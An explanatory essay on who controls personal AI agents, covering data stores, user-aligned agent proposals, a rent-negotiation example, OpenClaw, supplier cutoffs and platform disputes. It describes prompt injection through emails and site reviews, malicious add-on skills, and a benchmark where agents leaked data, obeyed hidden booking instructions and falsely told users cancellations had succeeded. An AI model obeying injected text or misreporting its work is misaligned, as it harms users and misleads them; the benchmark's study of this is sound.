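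Puda, a design from SoftBank and several smaller Japanese companies, depends less on other companies' cooperation because it records what a person does in her own browser. *Puda* (Maeda, Asai and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of detail that she can share with an outside AI agent. The most revealing is a summary of every page she visited, the next is a set of keywords, and the most private is a set of categories from a fixed list, which can't include an unexpected name or diagnosis.

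To test it, eight people browsed the web as 20 fictional characters. An AI agent planned trips from the resulting data, and an AI judge scored the plans from 1 to 5.

| Data the travel agent received | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 2.28 |
| Profile only | 3.30 |
| Profile and detailed categories | 4.20 |
| Profile and full browsing history | 4.32 |

Maeda and colleagues emphasize that categories achieved 97.2 percent of the score for the full history. This slightly overstates their value, because the profile alone achieved 76 percent. Categories captured 88 percent (0.90 of 1.02 points) of the improvement from adding the full history to the profile, which is still impressive. But the profile included the person's name, address and date of birth, so even the most private level identified her to the agent. The judge's scores also agreed only moderately with those of human raters.

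The prototype fell short of the design in two ways. Maeda and colleagues had not yet built the part that lets users authorize access. They also used one of OpenAI's cloud models to choose the categories, so the full browsing history left the user's control before Puda could protect it. They expect that models small enough for people to run themselves will soon be able to choose the categories.

If the result holds up with real users, Ana could keep her browsing history to herself and still get nearly as good a trip. She wouldn't need bargaining power for that, as long as the travel agent accepted categories. A memory is also useful to a single person, unlike a pod, which was of little use until other companies agreed to read it. This is a better reason to have a data store than any of the earlier projects offered, but Charlie and Puda must compete with AI services that already remember their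 users without any setup.

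## What giving each person an aligned AI would require

Someone who owns her agent's memory may control little else that the agent needs. Several proposals would give everyone an aligned AI, meaning one that reliably tries to do what its user wants, but they differ greatly in how much of the AI the user would own.

### What the proposals would give people

The most ambitious proposal is *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* by Séb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote it in a personal capacity. It starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbor could settle their dispute privately if bargaining were cheap. Bargaining is rarely cheap, because people have to find one another, agree on terms and enforce the deal. Krier expects AI agents to do all this for pennies. If Ana had a child with asthma, her agent could announce a high price for driving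 a diesel truck down her street, and the delivery company's agent would either pay it or choose another route. The agents of 10,000 residents could instantly form a coalition to bargain with a factory.

Krier calls such an agent a "fiduciary extension" of its user. A fiduciary is someone, such as a lawyer, who must put a client's interests first. Ana would have wide freedom to tune her agent and complete control over the "cognitive profile" it built of her, but other people could own the rest of the agent. Krier expects many agents to derive from a few large models and people to get theirs from companies whose terms they accept. A British government research funder's program thesis (Obadia, 2026) similarly describes agents as "faithful representatives" that each hold their user's private information.

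*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) proposes giving users much more: an "agent advocate" that acts only in its user's interests and runs on her own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. A platform agent also serves her, but a company with its own interests controls it. Kapoor and colleagues think advocates will probably need open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Few people would build their own agents, so small companies would do it for them, and governments would help pay for models and computing power that no platform owned. A small company could also build an advocate on a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic, but Kapoor and colleagues consider this too fragile because the supplier could change its strategy.

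In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues draw a different line, between "bring-your-own" agents and "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. An Anthropic-powered agent that shops for Ana at both Walmart and Amazon counts as her own because neither store controls it. Anthropic may have trained the model and may run it too, but that doesn't matter under this distinction because Anthropic isn't a party to the sale. Kapoor and colleagues would also ask whether Anthropic stood to gain from what she bought.

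Mark Zuckerberg's version leaves the least with the user, because Ana would choose her AI's goals but Meta could own everything else. In Meta's July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that everyone should have an extremely capable AI and direct it toward what they value in their own lives. He contrasted this with companies that would direct such AI centrally to automate all valuable work. Meta would build the infrastructure and the products, including glasses that pick up what the wearer sees and hears. It would also be careful about which models it made open. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, took this as a sign that Meta might release fewer open models.

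### What an agent needs to negotiate a rent renewal

Suppose Ana pays $1,500 a month for her apartment, and her landlord, a company, wants to raise the rent to $1,650. Her AI agent reads the lease, works out what she would accept, looks up similar apartments and bargains with the landlord's software. If she approves the result, her agent signs the new lease and pays the deposit. A system that can do all this needs at least seven parts.

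| Part | Who could hold it | What the holder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | An AI company, or anyone with a copy if it is open-weight | Withdraw it, raise the price or forbid some uses |
| Alignment training | The model's maker, the company selling the agent, or a group that retrains an open-weight model | Make the agent bargain less hard, or refuse some requests |
| Computing power | Ana, a cloud company or a public provider | Ration it, cut her off or, without encryption, read the negotiation |
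| Memory | Ana, the agent's provider or a separate data store | Learn the most she would pay, or refuse to hand her records over |
| Accounts and services | Her email provider, listing sites and the landlord | Block the agent, slow it down or show it worse options |
| Payments | A bank, card network or payment company | Decline the payment or charge a fee |
| Security updates | The model's maker, the agent's provider or volunteers | Change how the agent behaves, or stop fixing its flaws |

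The memory holds the most important secret in this negotiation, which is the highest rent Ana would pay. Suppose she would pay up to $1,640 a month rather than move out, and the landlord would accept as little as $1,540 rather than risk an empty apartment. Any rent in between suits both of them, so they are bargaining over $100 a month, or $1,200 a year. If the landlord learns her limit, it can hold out for $1,639 and leave her with almost none of that money.

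A company that supplied agents to both sides of a deal could know both sides' limits. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish a representative, such as a lawyer, from a go-between, such as a matchmaker, and ask how users could be sure that two agents weren't colluding. Krier hopes that zero-knowledge proofs and similar cryptographic methods will help. In principle, two agents could use them to check whether a deal was possible without either side learning the other's limit.

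If agents bargain better with more computing power, Shahidi and colleagues point out, the price of an agent's work might rise with the stakes. Ana has at most $1,200 a year to gain, so she shouldn't spend more than that. If her landlord owns 1,000 similar apartments, a $10,000 analysis of the local market costs it only $10 per lease. The advantage may be small, because Shahidi and colleagues expect extra computing power to help less and less. Krier would also subsidize poorer users, either with vouchers for agent services or with a basic allowance of computing power for everyone. He would reserve the generous vouchers for matters like health care and democratic decisions, so Ana might have to use the general allowance to negotiate her rent. Her agent could also bargain together with her neighbors' agents. Split among 200 tenants, the same analysis would cost $50 each.

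An agent that ran entirely at home would still need access to the landlord's system. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the agent between the user's device and the cloud. Ana's phone would keep her memory, plan the negotiation and make the final decision. Outside services would receive only a structured request, such as two bedrooms under $1,650 near her job, and return options with reasons that the phone could check. But the phone can't control other companies' listings or their booking and payment systems. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms open their systems to agents in exchange for customers who already know what they want, though a landlord with a long waiting list would have little reason to agree.

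Kapoor and colleagues want competition regulators to stop platforms from blocking agents, and perhaps to make platforms provide an interface for authorized ones. This can get awkward, as it did under the European messaging mandate, where Meta designed the gateway that its competitors have to use. Kapoor and colleagues also want credentials that identify who is responsible for each agent, and clearinghouses that secure deals between agents and watch for fraud. They don't expect clearinghouses to become the new platforms, because each would do one job while platforms bundle many. That isn't very reassuring, because a single job can still carry a lot of power. Deciding which certificate authorities a browser trusts is also one job, and the Russian government couldn't get its own authority accepted.

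A downloaded model stays the same until its user changes it, but the software around it needs regular security updates. An email from the landlord could contain hidden instructions telling the agent to accept the higher rent, and attackers will keep finding new ways to write such instructions. Ana's agent becomes easier to trick if she refuses updates, but if she accepts them automatically, whoever sends them can change what the agent does, much as the makers of two programs could change how Gnutella worked.

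### Aligned to whom, and set by whom?

An AI agent often has to decide things like what its user should write in a message, because she will never spell out everything she wants. Whoever trained the agent influenced how it makes those decisions. Email servers and blockchains didn't raise this problem. A mail server can read or lose a message, but it doesn't decide what the message should say.

Shahidi and colleagues divide the problem into learning a person's preferences and honoring them. Selling a house is fairly easy to delegate, since most sellers want a high price and a quick sale. Buying one is harder, because a buyer may care about dozens of things. Renewing a lease can also be hard to delegate, because Ana may care about the broken heating, her child's school and staying on good terms with the landlord as well as the rent. An agent might follow her instructions perfectly and save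 her $40 a month, yet start a feud with the landlord. The agent also has to judge when to act alone and when to ask her.

Krier argues that no single party should have full control of an agent. He describes nested layers of control. The law is the outermost layer, so the agent may not forge a payslip for Ana even if she wants one. Next come the provider's rules. One company might forbid its agents to invent rival offers, while another might allow some bluffing. Ana decides whatever the law and the provider leave open. If she finds the provider's rules too strict, she can switch to another provider, and Krier relies mainly on this competition to keep agents loyal.

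The law also determines what Ana has to bargain with. She starts from a strong position if the landlord must offer her a new lease at a regulated rent, but even a very capable agent can't do much for her if the landlord can evict her without a reason. Krier accepts that these starting rights matter just as much when bargaining becomes easier, and he would leave them to democratic politics.

Ana can read the law and vote for the people who write it, but she has no vote on the rules the provider trains into the model, and she may not be able to read them. OpenAI does publish its rules, in a document called the Model Spec. A new version, released on October 29, 2026, is built around five values: the model should be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as it can, be honest and open, help people make their own choices, and act with care. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec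 for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

An aligned AI must first be faithful to human intent, but several people may intend different things. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that every rule and instruction has a level of authority, and that the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. Neither developers nor users can override the hard rules, which are mostly prohibitions, such as the one against helping someone make a bomb. Defaults apply until somebody changes them, so Ana could tell the model to be blunt or to argue only her side.

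The developer's place in this order matters a great deal for Ana's rent. If she uses ChatGPT directly, only OpenAI's rules rank above her instructions. But if she uses an assistant on her landlord's website, built on the same model, the landlord is the developer, and its instructions outrank hers within OpenAI's limits. The same model could then represent the landlord instead of her.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found this chain of command essentially unchanged. Instructions at the highest level can come only from the Spec itself. In some of the new text, OpenAI favors individual control by limiting what an agent may do when it might think it knows better than its user. If Ana is about to send the landlord an angry email, the model can point out that she may regret it, but it should not treat its guess about what she would decide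 on reflection as her actual decision.

Few tenants would run into the hard rules, and some of those rules protect tenants, since the landlord's agent shouldn't forge documents either. The greater worry is that OpenAI can change the rules. It invites public comments and says many revisions came from them, but its own staff approve the final text.

Training also doesn't always produce the behavior the rules describe. OpenAI tested its models on scenarios meant to cover as much of the Spec as possible. GPT-4o complied 72 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking, a later model that OpenAI has since replaced, 87 percent. These scenarios don't represent ordinary conversations, so the later model's 13 percent failure rate is not how often a typical user would have met a violation. The Spec covers only part of the product. OpenAI notes that memory, monitoring and policy enforcement are separate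 from the model. A model could bargain faithfully for Ana while the company that stored its memory of her used that memory in ways she would object to.

### Three arrangements

Ana could run the agent on her own computer with an open-weight model. The model's maker couldn't read her limit or switch the agent off. Somebody else would still have trained the model, and Kapoor and colleagues note that Chinese models have to follow their government's rules. They also expect Meta and Google to forbid the use of their open models in agents that draw revenue away from their platforms. But Ana, or a group she trusted, could retrain her copy without the maker's cooperation.

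A criminal could also retrain a copy, and Kapoor and colleagues concede that agent advocates might embolden malicious users. Retraining would remove the provider's layer in Krier's scheme and leave only the law, which is usually enforced after the damage is done. Society can tolerate that for a dishonest rent negotiation but not for help making a pathogen, and this is the best argument for some limits that users can't remove.

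Most people would probably rather have someone else run the agent, as they did with email. Under the second arrangement, a company hosts the agent, but law or cryptography binds the company to be loyal to the user. An encrypted private cloud could let the company run the agent without seeing Ana's memory. The law could also impose a fiduciary duty, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that an agent's credentials could certify that the agent has this duty.

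These two protections guard against different betrayals. Encryption could keep Ana's $1,640 limit from the company, but it wouldn't reveal that the company had trained the agent to settle early. A fiduciary duty would forbid such training, but Ana would struggle to prove it had happened. If she pays $1,600, she can't know whether a loyal agent would have gotten $1,570. An auditor might find out by running thousands of test negotiations and checking whether landlords who did business with the company got better deals.

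Encryption wouldn't stop the company from closing her account either. If the company closed it, she would need her own copy of the memory and another agent that could use it. Zhang and colleagues therefore want users to be able to switch providers without losing their personal data.

The third arrangement is the platform agent. A listing site that earned a fee for every signed lease would benefit if Ana signed any lease soon. Its agent might still be the easiest to use, and Shahidi and colleagues say such agents have better access to the platform's own data and tools. But the agent could steer her without giving obviously bad advice. Zhang and colleagues describe how small, reasonable-looking choices can add up over a long task. For instance, the agent might leave out two cheaper apartments because they were on a competitor's site.

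Zuckerberg's proposal fits this arrangement, because Meta sells advertising and runs a marketplace where landlords list apartments. The advocates that Kapoor and colleagues describe could fit either of the other two. Krier's advocate would usually be a hosted agent, but competition would provide most of the protection that a legal duty provides in the second arrangement. A bring-your-own agent could fit any of the three.

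Ana's agent could also change from one type to another without her doing anything. A hosted agent whose provider earns only her subscription fee becomes a platform agent when the provider starts taking commissions from landlords. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that companies building agent advocates will have the same profit incentive and may later turn those agents into platform agents.

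## Who controls the parts of today's personal AI agents

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and instruct through chat apps. It is the closest thing so far to the agent Kapoor and colleagues want everyone to have. In the summer of 2026, the project reported 4.5 million new installations a week. Its first year is the best available evidence of which parts of an agent people can control themselves.

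### OpenClaw's first year

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the agent on November 24, 2025, as a weekend project called Clawdbot. According to *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a study that classifies agent software, the first version ran only on Macs, received instructions over WhatsApp and relied on Anthropic's model Claude. After Anthropic raised trademark concerns about the name, the project became Moltbot, then OpenClaw two days later, on January 29, 2026. OpenClaw also worked with other companies' models and came with ClawHub, a marketplace for add-ons called skills.

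Within four days, 60,000 people had starred the project on GitHub. By March 3 it had 250,829 stars, more than the web-programming tool React had collected in ten years. A star is a bookmark, so these figures measure interest rather than use.

In mid-February 2026, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI (Willison, 2026). He wrote on his blog, steipete, that he had spent 13 years building a company and didn't want to build another. His next goal was an agent that "even my mum can use", which he thought would require the latest models and research. OpenClaw would move to an independent foundation.

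In *How Long Will Your Claw Be Open?*, the journalist John Battelle (2026) expected the project's independence to be temporary. He argued that browsers, phones and social networks all began with open tinkering and came under the control of a few corporations, and noted that OpenAI itself began as a nonprofit. His claim that this "always" happens is too strong, since podcasting stayed open, but OpenAI does have influence over the project.

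The foundation opened in July 2026 as an American nonprofit with a full-time staff. Its announcement says that "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones". He also leads a team at OpenAI that works on shared product improvements. OpenAI is a major donor and supports the project with computing for its models, but it doesn't own the code, and the license lets anyone copy, change or sell it. Li and colleagues classified more than 50 derivatives. Microsoft has built a product on OpenClaw, and Tencent pays full-time maintainers, so companies with the means to start a rival version already know the code well.

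A rival version would protect users only if they switched to it. Most would probably keep taking updates from the original, which gives whoever approves those updates a good deal of power. OpenClaw 2.0, for example, changed the agent's installation, memory, plugins and security in one release, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026).

### What runs on the user's machine

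Suppose Ana texts her agent to ask when her lease ends. WhatsApp carries the message to OpenClaw on her computer, which adds anything it has stored about her apartment and sends the request to a model. The model replies with a command to open the lease. OpenClaw runs the command, sends the text of the lease to the model, and forwards the model's answer to Ana.

In this example, OpenClaw and its memory are on Ana's machine, but the model usually isn't. The strongest models need much more computing power than a household has, and companies like OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their best ones for download. Ana's files therefore stay at home only until a request needs them. Here, the model's supplier receives her lease but not the rest of her records.

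The machine that runs a personal agent may belong to someone other than its user. The documentation for OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) has instructions for running the agent on a Raspberry Pi and on servers rented from Microsoft, Google, Hetzner and many others. That release introduced full backups, which should make it easier to leave a hosting company.

OpenClaw keeps an agent's memory separate from its model, so Ana can change models without losing the memory. According to the conference organizer AI Engineer, users can connect either hosted or local models while the agent's records stay on their own machines. If the company that supplies the model also stores the assistant's memory, a user who switches to another company has to replace the model and move the memory at the same time.

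### When a supplier changes its terms

In spring 2026 Anthropic limited the use of its Pro and Max subscriptions in outside agents, including OpenClaw. Customers who paid per request could continue as before. Anthropic had an ordinary commercial reason for the limits. A subscription costs the same however much the customer uses it, and an agent can run all night. If a customer paid $100 a month and her agent used $400 worth of computing, Anthropic would lose $300. But the limits also gave subscribers a reason to use Anthropic's own agents, which their subscriptions still covered.

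Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (March 27, 2026) explained how people who had lost access could switch to open-weight models. They could use a model run by a hosting company, which Hugging Face called the fastest way back to a capable agent, or download one and run it at home. The example for home use was a compressed version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which works well on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. Either way, users had to install or sign up for something and change a few lines of OpenClaw's settings.

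Hugging Face makes money from hosting models, so it had an interest in making the move sound easy. Still, these instructions are strong evidence that a supplier can't trap an OpenClaw user. Anthropic partly reversed the limits in June, as the exit view would predict, since customers could go elsewhere. But Anthropic may instead have found a cheaper way to serve them.

OpenAI's dispute with Cursor was about who controlled the relationship with the customer. Cursor is a programming tool that offers models from several companies, and about a million people pay for it. SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, bought Cursor's maker for about $60 billion in August 2026. On August 28, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to stop supplying Cursor with models. It proposed November 12 as the shutoff date and said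 Cursor would get no new models in the meantime.

OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It also said it had to be more careful about who used its forthcoming Astra model. OpenAI's contract with Cursor let it cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, replied that the company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure for our business", as The AI Downside's *OpenAI Is Cutting Cursor Off From Its Models* (2026) reports.

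IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the withdrawal turned access to models into a competitive weapon, since OpenAI sells its own programming agent. Anthropic had done the same in June 2025, when it cut off Windsurf, another programming tool, after news emerged that OpenAI planned to buy it. That purchase later fell through.

The damage to Cursor was probably small. *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Model Supply After SpaceX's $60 Billion Acquisition* (Hart, 2026) reports that Truell put OpenAI's share of Cursor's AI traffic at only 5 percent. Within hours of the announcement, Anthropic said it would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to a news report carried by Euronext. Programmers could still use OpenAI's models in Cursor by connecting their own accounts. A company that had built its product around one model would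 have been hurt much more by losing it.

The law offers little help when a provider cuts off a customer. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that Europe's rules on switching cloud providers protect only customers who choose to leave.

Both cases suggest that a model is a different kind of dependency from Bluesky's identity directory. A supplier can withdraw a model, the most important part of an agent, overnight, but two agents can deal with each other while using different models. Losing one model is a nuisance as long as several good ones are for sale. If only one company had a model good enough for the work, every agent's owner would depend on that company's terms.

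### Where people run their own models

Ollama is a popular program for running open-weight models. By default it accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but some common ways of installing it open it to the internet with no password. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for such servers every day for a year, starting in February 2025. They found 152,137 addresses in all and about 13,000 on an average day.

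| Hosting company | Share of observations |
|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | 9.75% |
| Akamai/Linode | 7.70% |
| Hetzner | 6.27% |
| Contabo | 5.13% |
| Tencent Cloud | 4.66% |
| Top five together | 33.51% |
| Top ten together | 46.69% |

These shares give more weight to servers that stayed open longer. The leading companies have large shares, but the total is spread over thousands of networks, and the HHI by network is only 243.

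The sample represents personal AI poorly. The scan misses most people who run a model on a desktop machine, because a home router normally hides the computers behind it. Rented cloud servers usually have public addresses, so the study probably overstates the share of self-run models hosted in data centers. The scan also misses people who protected their servers.

Many of these servers can't be running personal agents. The most common model on them, smollm2:135m, is only 271 megabytes and far too weak for a task like negotiating a lease. Perhaps someone installed it to test a server and forgot about it.

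For five known security flaws, Xu and colleagues followed the addresses running software old enough to have them. At most 2.9 percent of those addresses had a fixed version by the end of the study, and between 30 and 65 percent had disappeared. Some owners of the missing addresses may have updated the software at a new address, but many people who controlled their own updates evidently didn't install them. Neglecting updates would be more serious for an agent with access to someone's email and bank account.

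OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Most of these people probably use a chatbot more than an agent, and many use both services. Even if every new OpenClaw installation belonged to a different person who kept using it, OpenClaw would need just over five years at its July installation rate to reach 1.2 billion users.

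### Tools and the companies in front of them

An agent also needs tools, such as a calendar or a flight search. Many agents reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the server that provides a tool can run on the user's machine or remotely, on somebody else's. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* tried to reach 179 remote server addresses in June 2025 and connected to 76. Cloudflare's network handled 65 of those, or 85.5 percent, which gives an HHI of about 7,360.

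That figure reflects Smithery, a commercial directory, more than it reflects MCP. The researcher took most of the addresses from Smithery, and all 56 of the servers listed there that responded were on its own hosting service. The other 20 came from the official MCP registry, and none used Smithery. If all of Smithery's servers are behind Cloudflare, as the totals suggest, Cloudflare handled 9 of the remaining 20, and the HHI for those 20 was about 2,750. This is still highly concentrated under American merger guidelines, but 20 servers are too few to say much about the whole market.

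Smithery may have more control over an agent's tools than Cloudflare does. Of Smithery's 56 servers, 53 required a login, and Smithery handles logins centrally for the tools it hosts. It could therefore block an agent from all of those tools at once. A developer could avoid this by moving a tool elsewhere, but agents would then need the new address.

OpenClaw's own marketplace, ClawHub, began with much looser controls. Li and colleagues report that an early audit by Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 on ClawHub, about 12 percent. Later reporting raised the number to 1,184. Few users can inspect a skill's code themselves, so somebody has to decide which skills are safe, just as mail providers have to decide what is spam. The more people rely on ClawHub's screening, the more power its operators will have over which skills users find.

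### Platforms that shut agents out

A shop could refuse to deal with Ana's agent even if she owned it outright. The best-known dispute of this kind is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company whose browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon sued in November 2025, arguing that Comet broke computer-access laws by entering customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and passing itself off as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that an assistant should have the same rights as its user, and that Amazon wanted shoppers to keep seeing its advertisements.

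In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet browser out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. The judge reasoned that a customer's permission was not the same as Amazon's. An appeals court soon put the order on hold. Facebook had used a similar argument to win its case against Power Ventures, even though users had agreed to let Power Ventures into their accounts.

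Amazon has some fair concerns, since a shop needs to know whether software is placing orders, especially when an order goes wrong and the customer wants a refund. But Amazon also sells advertising and has its own shopping agents, so it benefits when a rival's agent can't access its store. EBay has taken a narrower approach. Since February 2026, its user agreement has barred agents that place orders without human review.

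A lawsuit works best against a company like Perplexity. Amazon could hardly sue every household that runs OpenClaw, but it could close the accounts of customers whose agents it detected. Companies that own chat apps have similar power. Meta kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp until the European Commission stepped in. Amazon may be harder to replace than WhatsApp, because an OpenClaw user could move the agent to Telegram or Discord within minutes but might not find an equally good store.

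### Does the agent serve its user?

An agent inside the shop is only useful if it resists the shop's tricks. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) used simulated bookings to test whether agents do. It first appeared in July 2026, and Liu later rebuilt it from scratch and replaced the original results.

In each test, an agent receives a request, such as booking a flight, along with the user's standing instructions, past preferences and 12 private details. It must choose the cheapest of six options that meets the user's needs, share only what the service requires, and ask before sharing two particular details or spending above a set amount. The simulated website is designed to steer the agent. Liu created 192 situations, ran a plain version of each, then changed one thing at a time. A run succeeds only if the agent books correctly, protects the user's data, stays within its authority and reports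 truthfully.

Liu tested 17 open-weight models, and their success rates ranged from 2 to 82 percent. A simple program with fixed rules scored 100 percent without asking any unnecessary questions, so the tasks were possible. The more successful models also bothered the user less.

| What the website did | What Liu measured | Plain version | With the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added two "recommended" fields to a form | Agent sent a detail the service didn't need | 2.4% | 58% |
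| Hid a request for private details in a review | At least one of those details reached the seller | 0.7% | 41% |
| Hid an instruction to book a pricier option in a review | Agent booked it | 12% | 33% |
| Ticked an extra in advance | Agent bought an unwanted extra | 0% | 11.3% |
| Put a countdown on a pricier option | Agent booked it | 11% | 14% |
| Labeled a pricier option "Sponsored" and "Best match" | Agent booked it | 11% | 12% |

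Asking for data worked much better than advertising. Advertising may have failed partly because the simulated user told the agent to take the cheapest suitable option. Real people seldom give such exact instructions, and an agent told to find "a nice hotel" might be much easier to sway.

Instructions made a similar difference when agents tried to cancel subscriptions. When the user had ruled out special offers in advance, no agent accepted one or agreed to a pause in 1,343 attempts. Without that instruction, agents did so 168 times, and three models accounted for nearly all of these cases. In 184 of the 440 cases where an obstructed cancellation failed, the agent told the user it had succeeded, so Ana would keep paying for something she thought she had canceled.

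Adding a checklist of the user's interests to the agent's instructions raised the success rate by 9 percentage points on one model and 5 on another. Software that removed promotions, reviews and optional form fields helped a little less. Neither measure stopped agents from sharing details that the user had told them to ask about first. Across all the models, this happened in 22 percent of the runs that used neither measure. Usually the service needed the detail, but the agent hadn't asked the user before sharing it.

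These results complicate Hugging Face's advice. The model it suggested for home use, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, succeeded only 35 percent of the time, even without the compression that a home computer would need. Google's Gemma-4-31B, which is about the same size, succeeded 82 percent of the time. The choice between these two models mattered more than any single trick in the test. Someone who leaves a supplier in a hurry could easily end up owning an agent that gives away their data.

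Liu didn't test closed models, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent rented from OpenAI or Anthropic would be more loyal. Liu also ran the reasoning models with reasoning turned off or reduced, and they might do better with it on.

### What nobody has counted

The most important missing number is the share of personal agents that use a model on their owner's hardware. OpenClaw's installation count doesn't distinguish local models from hosted ones, or daily users from people who tried the agent once. Download counts for open-weight models don't measure local use either, since a hosting company might download a model once and serve a million people with it.

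No public count exists, either, of how many OpenClaw users changed models when Anthropic imposed its limits, or how many of them went back in June. Those figures would test the exit view much better than the partial reversal does. Anthropic could estimate them from its own traffic, and companies that host open-weight models could look for a jump in new customers that spring. Neither method would count people who switched to running a model at home, because a properly run home model sits behind a router and needs no account anywhere.

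## Would AI break the pattern or strengthen it?

The prediction that personal AI will recentralize like the older systems rests on four premises: people will have someone else run their agents, the agents will depend on functions that only a few operators can supply, those operators will profit from closing their systems, and users will find it hard to leave or won't notice when they should. The older cases may be a poor guide, because an AI agent, unlike a mail server, can change these conditions by doing some of the work that people used to hand over to others.

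### Who does the administration?

An AI agent can do most of the dull work of keeping a server patched, backed up and free of intruders. Hardly any owners of the exposed Ollama servers installed fixes for known flaws, though an agent could have done it overnight. AI also makes software easier to write, as Marlinspike hoped. In *My first impressions of web3*, he complained that software had become harder to make during his lifetime and that distributed systems tended to make it harder still. With coding agents, volunteers working on a chat app can now add features that once took a paid team.

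His point about slow protocols still partly holds. AI could write the code to add encryption to every mail program within a month, but providers would still have to agree on one standard and turn it on. An AI administrator also can't make Gmail accept mail from a home server.

Someone also has to control the AI administrator, because an agent that can fix anything on Ana's server can change anything on it. If the agent runs on a rented model, she avoids relying on a hosting company but gives the model's supplier similar power over her server. If a million households rely on the same model, a single error by the model could break all their servers at once, much as one bad file stopped Cloudflare's network. A small model on her own machine is probably good enough for backups and updates, but it may not be for security, because attackers can rent the best models.

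### The cost of a good model

Anyone can set up a mail server, but few organizations can train a leading AI model. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027.

Krier thinks this will concentrate power less than it seems to. A company trains a model once but pays to run it every time someone uses it, and using a huge general model for small tasks is wasteful. He therefore expects companies to compress large models into many cheap, specialized ones. Open-weight models also limit concentration. *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (Epoch AI, October 2025) found them close behind the best closed models, and the gap was still a matter of months in late 2026. A few companies could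 pay for training while thousands of others ran the resulting models, as long as some developers kept releasing expensive models for free.

People who want to run these models at home also need enough memory. A model with 35 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 17.5 gigabytes and fits on a good home computer. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes at the same precision, far more than ordinary home computers have. Households compete with AI data centers for memory chips, and the shortage has raised the prices of phones and computers, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026).

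### When a few months' lag matters

A model that is six months behind can still plan meals or fill in a tax form. But the result of bargaining depends on how good the other side's agent is. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites experiments that found "large disparities" in the deals different AI agents obtained.

Ana and her landlord were bargaining over $1,200 a year. Suppose equally good agents split this evenly, while a better agent gets three-quarters. If only the landlord upgrades, Ana's share falls from $600 to $300, so a matching upgrade is worth at most $300 a year to her. Across 1,000 similar apartments, the landlord's upgrade is worth $300,000 a year. If both upgrade, they split the money evenly again, but both have paid an AI company. A tenant whose model is always a few months behind could get the smaller share every year, even though the model keeps improving.

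Better agents don't always help their users, either. Hadfield and Koh point out that people can gain an advantage by giving a negotiator different preferences from their own, and that AI makes this easier. Suppose Ana tells her agent never to pay more than $1,570 a month, and the landlord tells its agent never to accept less than $1,610. There is no deal, although any rent between $1,540 and $1,640 would have suited both. A trusted mediator could find a rent both would accept, but if everyone used the same mediator, that mediator would be another point of control.

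### Would competition keep agents loyal?

Krier argues that AI agents have much weaker network effects than social media, so people can leave a bad provider without losing touch with their friends. He writes that with switching costs near zero, "parasitic agents get quickly identified and abandoned."

He is right that two agents can usually deal with each other whatever models they use. But Kapoor and colleagues warn that platforms could design their systems to work best with their own agents. Cheap bargaining may also flood people with unwanted messages, as cheap email did. If an inquiry costs a fraction of a cent, a landlord with one vacant apartment might get 10,000. Shahidi and colleagues expect this kind of congestion. Landlords would need filters, which would probably favor agents from large companies with established reputations, as spam filters favor Gmail.

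Kapoor and colleagues also expect switching to become harder as agents learn about their users. After several years, an agent might have learned which of Ana's deadlines are firm and how she likes to handle conflict, and a new agent would serve her worse until it learned the same things. AI may partly solve this problem, because Ana could ask her old agent to write down everything it has learned about her, then give the file to the new one. That works well for facts and written preferences. But if the company has trained a private version of its model on her behavior, some of what the agent learned exists only as changes to the model's parameters, which a competitor can't import.

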